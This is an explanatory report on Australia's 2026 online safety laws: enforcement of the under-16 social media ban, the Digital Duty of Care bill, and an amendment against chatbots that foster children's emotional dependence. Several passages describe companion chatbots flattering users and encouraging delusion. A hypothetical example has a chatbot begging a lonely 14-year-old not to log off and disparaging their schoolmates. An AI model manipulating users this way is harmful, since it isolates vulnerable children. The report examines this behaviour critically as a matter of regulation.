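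By the end of March, Inman Grant had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. eSafety criticised platforms in *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* for letting under-16s repeat the same age check until they passed, and for doing too little to stop them from opening new accounts. It also objected to platforms inviting children to take an age check even if they had already declared an age under 16. A companion app that used age checks this way would have the same weakness.

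Wells was harsher than the Commissioner. She accused the platforms of doing "the absolute bare minimum because they want these laws to fail" (San Mateo Daily Journal, *Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube aren't fully complying with child account ban*). She expected eSafety to "throw the book at them" if it found systematic failures (The Nightly, *Tech giants Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube investigated*).

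The evidence on children's access is mixed. In May, Inman Grant told a Senate committee that the number of under-16s holding accounts had fallen by 37 per cent by March, as CathNews (2026) reported. A follow-up eSafety survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, conducted in March and April, suggests a smaller fall of about a fifth. It found that 42.1 per cent had an account on at least one restricted platform, down from 52.4 per cent before the law began. The two figures may be based on different measures.

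In the same survey, 81.5 per cent of children had still used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). Some of that use is legal, because the law restricts accounts and a child can watch YouTube without one. A platform could therefore comply fully and have many child users.

Punishing a company has taken much longer than removing accounts. eSafety (2026) had hoped to decide on at least some of its five investigations by the middle of the year. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum penalty for systematic breaches to A$99 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026). On 20 October, more than ten months after the law took effect, Wells said that the Commissioner was still using her powers "to prepare her case". Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported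 that the case would target Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. Two days later, de Guzman (2026) reported a separate class action against Meta over alleged harm to children.

These companies are some of the richest in the world, with well-known products and a great deal to lose in Australia. Companion makers are harder to pursue. Nomi had seven staff, and a company of that size can leave the country or not reply. But if a companion maker blocks the restricted material instead of checking ages, eSafety can test the chatbot's replies, which is easier than proving that a platform's whole age-checking system is unreasonable.

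The under-16 law may not survive in its present form. Australia's High Court was hearing challenges to it on 3 November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

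## From refusing a ban to a law on emotional dependence, June to November 2026

In June 2026, when the under-16 law was six months old, the independent member of Parliament Kate Chaney was at the centre of a push to extend it to AI chatbots. Her *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia's under-16 social media ban* (2026), a summary of a news article on her website, describes the debate. Chaney thought governments had left social media alone for too long and were now dealing with the damage. "Now is the chance to get ahead of the curve on AI," she said.

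The experts who supported her worried more about the relationship itself than about sexual content. Jeannie Paterson, who co-directs the University of Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, said companions act too much like a mirror. They agree with users and encourage them, she said, and the conversation becomes "more and more delusional". Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney wanted stronger safeguards against addiction and dangerous thinking. The opposition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, also said AI could take children "to really dark places".

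The government rejected a blanket ban on teenagers using chatbots. Wells said that existing laws protected young people from AI-related harms. Chaney's summary of the reply does not name the laws, but Wells probably meant the chatbot codes, since she had promoted them on television in March.

Wells was right about sexual and self-harm material, which the codes restrict for everyone under 18. An age limit of 16 would not have protected a 17-year-old. But her reply did not address Paterson's point, because a chatbot can flatter and isolate a child without producing any restricted material.

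A sensible ban would also have been hard to draft. Most children who confide in a chatbot use a general assistant, so a ban on companions alone would miss them, while a ban on all chatbots would take away a tool many use for homework. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a related argument about American bills. It argued that legislators were copying age checks and blanket bans from social media, where they had not worked, and preferred parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

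Wells did not think the existing laws were good enough in general, and a broader law was already on the way when she turned down the ban. Early in 2026, she had said that the Online Safety Act took "a real whack-a-mole approach" and named the Digital Duty of Care as the next step (Australian Government, *Address, Safer Internet Day 2026 event, Canberra*, 2026). The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) records that officials were already drafting it in May.

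### The July promise and the September draft

In July, Wells and five other ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. The first, with Wells in charge, was a duty of care that "puts the onus on AI companies" to build in safety and deal with harm before it happens (the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*). Wells had presented the duty before, but mostly as a way to make social media platforms deal with the harm they caused. The ministers now promised in writing that it would apply to AI companies.

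The consumer group ACCAN praised the package on 20 July but hoped for "real enforcement" (*Communications consumer peak body welcomes AI guardrails to harness benefits, manage risk*, 2026). Kate Chaney was more doubtful and said the ministers had given no timetable (*Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail*, 2026).

The government published a draft bill on 8 September and allowed two weeks for comments. At the launch, recorded in the Australian Government's *Press conference, Canberra*, Wells stood beside Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and parents whose children had died. She said the duty would cover games, chatbots and the wider web as well as social media. Her examples of chatbot harm were a girl learning how to live on 600 calories a day and a teenager learning how to self-harm.

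Both are serious, but the codes already restricted material that encourages disordered eating or self-harm. Neither example was about a child growing attached to a chatbot, and the draft did not mention that harm.

### How the duty works

The central rule in the September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) requires whoever provides or controls an online service to ensure "a safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. That means protecting everyone in Australia from seriously harmful material and conduct, such as child abuse, terrorism and encouragement of suicide. Companies must also protect under-18s from a longer list of harms, including pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, bullying, and anything else that could seriously harm a child.

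The draft covers nearly every kind of online service. A stand-alone companion app would normally be covered as a "designated internet service", the category it normally falls under in the codes. The draft also has an item for services that let people generate material with AI and share it through another service, but a private chat with a companion might not fit that description, since the child need not share anything. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* confirms that the law Parliament passed applies to AI chatbot providers.

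A provider must assess the risks of its service in writing. Under the draft, the assessment has to include:

- every reasonably foreseeable risk, with the content or design features that cause it and the people it may affect
- how likely and how severe each risk is
- what the company has done or will do about it
- how well the company expects those measures to work, and why

The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before any change that could create a new risk. It must keep each assessment for six years and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days if she asks. The codes also require a risk assessment, but only for the five kinds of material they cover. Some companion makers would struggle with the new assessment. Chub AI, for example, had no error rates for any of its safety tools, so it could hardly have explained how well it expected them to work.

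"Reasonably practicable" limits what a company has to do. The company must weigh how likely and serious a harm is, what it knows or ought to know, and what measures are available. It must do this before it considers the cost and the effect on users' privacy, including whether either is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A small company could argue that a measure costs too much, but it would struggle to make that case if the measure was cheap and the danger to children was obvious.

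The draft sets the maximum penalty for a breach at 60,000 penalty units, which is A$21.84 million at the current A$364 a unit, according to Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*. The maximum for a corporation is five times as high, or A$109.2 million. *AI Emotional Dependence Ban for Kids Passes in Australia* (Mills, 2026) gives the same figure for the October bill.

The draft delays the duty until 12 months after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into law, so the duty cannot start before late November 2027. The draft would also repeal the industry codes and standards on the day the duty starts. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), a government summary of the reform's expected effects, describes a slower change, in which the duty "eventually" replaces the codes after a transition. Either way, the government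 plans for the chatbot codes to be temporary.

That carries some risk, because the codes tell companies fairly exactly when to check ages, whereas a general duty leaves more to their judgement. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the passed law does keep age checks for pornography and that companies must assess their risks in writing every year.

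### The power Wells gave up

The September draft let the minister add new harms to both lists after asking the Commissioner for advice. In the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the conservative Coalition objected that this left politicians with too much power over lawful speech.

Wells defended the power at the launch with an example from the previous summer, when people used the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images from photographs. She said the government could not act against Grok under the laws of the time. With the new power, she could have consulted the Commissioner and declared the practice a serious harm within weeks, and the Senate could have overturned her decision when it returned in February. She asked whether the Coalition would rather recall Parliament "every time there's a new Grok".

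She either lost that argument or decided it was not worth having. The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) reported that the bill she introduced on 15 October no longer included the power. The bill also had new exemptions for public interest journalism. These changes did not win over the Coalition, whose deputy leader Jane Hume had said on 14 October that there was "kind of nothing in it that we can support".

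The concession answered the strongest part of the censorship complaint. It also meant that the government would have to go through Parliament to name a new harm from chatbots, which it did within a fortnight.

### Chaney's amendment

On 27 October, Albanese said in a speech that members of Parliament should treat stories of people befriending chatbots as "a huge wake up call". The next day the government accepted an amendment from Chaney, and the House of Representatives passed the amended bill.

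The amendment adds a type of chatbot behaviour to the harms that companies must protect children from. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which drew on a Guardian report, the amendment covers anything a chatbot produces or does that both "simulates emotional intimacy" and "encourages or fosters" a child's reliance on the chatbot as a substitute for other people.

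The amendment restricts what a chatbot does to children, and Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* noted that it does not stop children from using chatbots. Some coverage made the rule sound much broader. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* described a ban on chatbots that try to become intimate with their users, which would cover most companions and their adult customers.

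This wording comes from the bill that left the House in October. Accounts of the final law in late November describe changes to penalties, lawsuits and the definition of hostility towards women, but none to the chatbot wording. It very probably became law as Chaney wrote it, though those accounts do not repeat it.

There was still no ban, so Wells could fairly say she had kept to her position. But the government had now accepted that existing rules left a gap, as Chaney had complained in June. Albanese, rather than Wells, made the best-known public argument for filling it.

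### What it adds to the codes

Suppose a 14-year-old with few friends talks every evening to a companion app that plays a devoted best friend. The chatbot never produces sexual or violent material or encourages self-harm. But whenever the child tries to log off, it begs them to stay. It says it will be lonely and that nobody at school understands them as well as it does.

Neither the codes nor the under-16 law covers this conversation. Chaney's amendment requires the company to deal with the risk, because the chatbot simulates intimacy and encourages the child to depend on it instead of on other people. The company might train the chatbot to accept every user's goodbye without pleading, or check ages and give children a less clingy version. Either way, the child can keep the account.

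The same chatbot would probably be within the law if it were just as affectionate but told the child to ring a friend. A homework assistant that a student could not manage without would probably be within the law too, as long as it did not simulate a close relationship with the student.

A companion that never begs or criticises anyone's friends is harder to judge. It may just be pleasant company at any hour, and a shy child may gradually stop seeing other people. The word "fosters" could cover such a product even if nobody at the company intended this effect. But the regulator would need to show that the chatbot was encouraging the dependence, and that the child was not just lonely to begin with. Begging a child to stay is much easier to prove, because the words are in the chat.

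### The deal with the Greens

No party has a majority in the Senate, and the Coalition would not support the bill, so the government needed the Greens' votes. The government and the Greens reached a deal on 24 November. The next day the Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 and the House gave its final approval by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

The Greens got the maximum penalty raised from A$109 million to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue, which could be billions of dollars for a company like Meta or Google. For a small companion maker, a percentage alone would lower the maximum. If its revenue were A$20 million, 5 per cent would be A$1 million. But Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026) gives the maximum as 5 per cent of revenue or A$109.2 million, which suggests that the fixed amount survives as an alternative. The percentage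 is larger only for companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion, so the fixed amount is probably the maximum for most companion makers.

The final law also lets people sue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes two legal scholars on the change. Tina Popa of RMIT University said the original plan aimed to prevent harm but gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards. Aashish Srivastava of Monash University said people could now pursue a company themselves when it breached the duty, without relying on the eSafety Commissioner to act. Popa spoke of social media companies, but Called It reports that the right also covers AI providers, which makes sense if the right depends on the duty.

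These descriptions suggest that a claimant would have to prove that the company breached its duty, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the company's product caused the harm. Neither scholar explains how strong the proof of causation must be or what kinds of harm count. In the case of the 14-year-old, the chat records might show the breach clearly. Causation would be much harder to prove, since a lonely child may have turned to the app because of problems that would have got worse anyway. A family might do better with a claim over a specific event, such as treatment the child needed, than with one over lost friendships.

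### Objections and Wells's answers

The United States government opposed the law from the start. In September a White House spokesperson warned trading partners against fines and "other forms of extortion" aimed at American technology companies. According to Cyber Daily's *Digital duty of care* (2026), Wells replied that nobody had given her that feedback on this law, and that Australia was a sovereign nation with "the right to defend Australian parents and kids". On the eve of the final vote, the US ambassador, David Brat, said the law would burden American companies more than their competitors, and that "vaguely defined 'harms'" and huge penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

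The communications department estimated that the reforms would cost Australian businesses A$1.408 million a year. That does not answer Brat on cost, because the estimate leaves out American companies and predates the Greens' deal, which raised the penalties. Wells's reply was about fairness. "Big tech is not a protected species in Australia," she told reporters shortly before the draft came out, in remarks the Australian Government published, and she compared the duty with safety standards for cars, food and toys. She also promised that the law would not cover low-risk small businesses, such as a café with a website. The September draft went further by letting the minister exempt any service with minimal use in Australia, even a risky one, so an obscure companion app might qualify.

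The censorship objection had more support at home. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill a "blank check for political censorship". Wells had been asked in September whether regulators could use the law against political misinformation, and had said she could "emphatically rule that out". She said adults would lose access only to illegal content and the extra restrictions were for children.

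Her summary oversimplified the draft slightly. The draft's list for adults includes material that encourages self-harm or illicit drug use, even if the encouragement itself is not a crime. The communications department also acknowledged that cautious companies might remove more than the law intended, and Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026) raised a possible chilling effect on free expression. These worries are reasonable for social media, where a company that deletes too much silences its users. They apply less to Chaney's amendment, because a company that stops its chatbot from begging a child to stay is changing its own product without preventing anyone from expressing a political opinion.

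At the launch, a journalist reminded Wells that platforms had asked for clear definitions during the consultation. The journalist asked whether a company would be fined whenever harassment occurred, or had to design its service to prevent it. Wells said companies had to identify and reduce risks in advance, and that the eSafety Commissioner would decide whether they had. She said nobody would be surprised by the "common sense definitions" in the draft.

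That is a fair answer for pornography or child abuse material, which regulators have been defining for decades. Emotional dependence is new to them, and companies have no settled test for when a chatbot starts to replace a child's friends. The draft lets the Commissioner publish guidelines, which makers of companion chatbots will need before the duty starts.

The argument for accepting some vagueness is that technology changes faster than specific laws can. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, an independent review of the Online Safety Act recommended a general duty for this reason. Like the codes, the draft duty did not mention dependence, though its wording about anything that could seriously harm a child might cover it. Chaney still thought dependence was worth naming explicitly.

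Other scholars wanted the law to do more. Rashina Hoda, a software researcher at Monash University, welcomed the inclusion of chatbots but said that protection "should extend to all users". She pointed to people with mental health conditions who use chatbots as a kind of therapist, sometimes with drastic results. The general duty also protects adults, for example if a chatbot encourages suicide. But Chaney's amendment protects only children, so a company may still sell adults a companion that acts clingy and jealous.

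Taylor has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election. Since the duty is unlikely to start before late 2027, makers of companion chatbots might have to comply for only a few months before the election.
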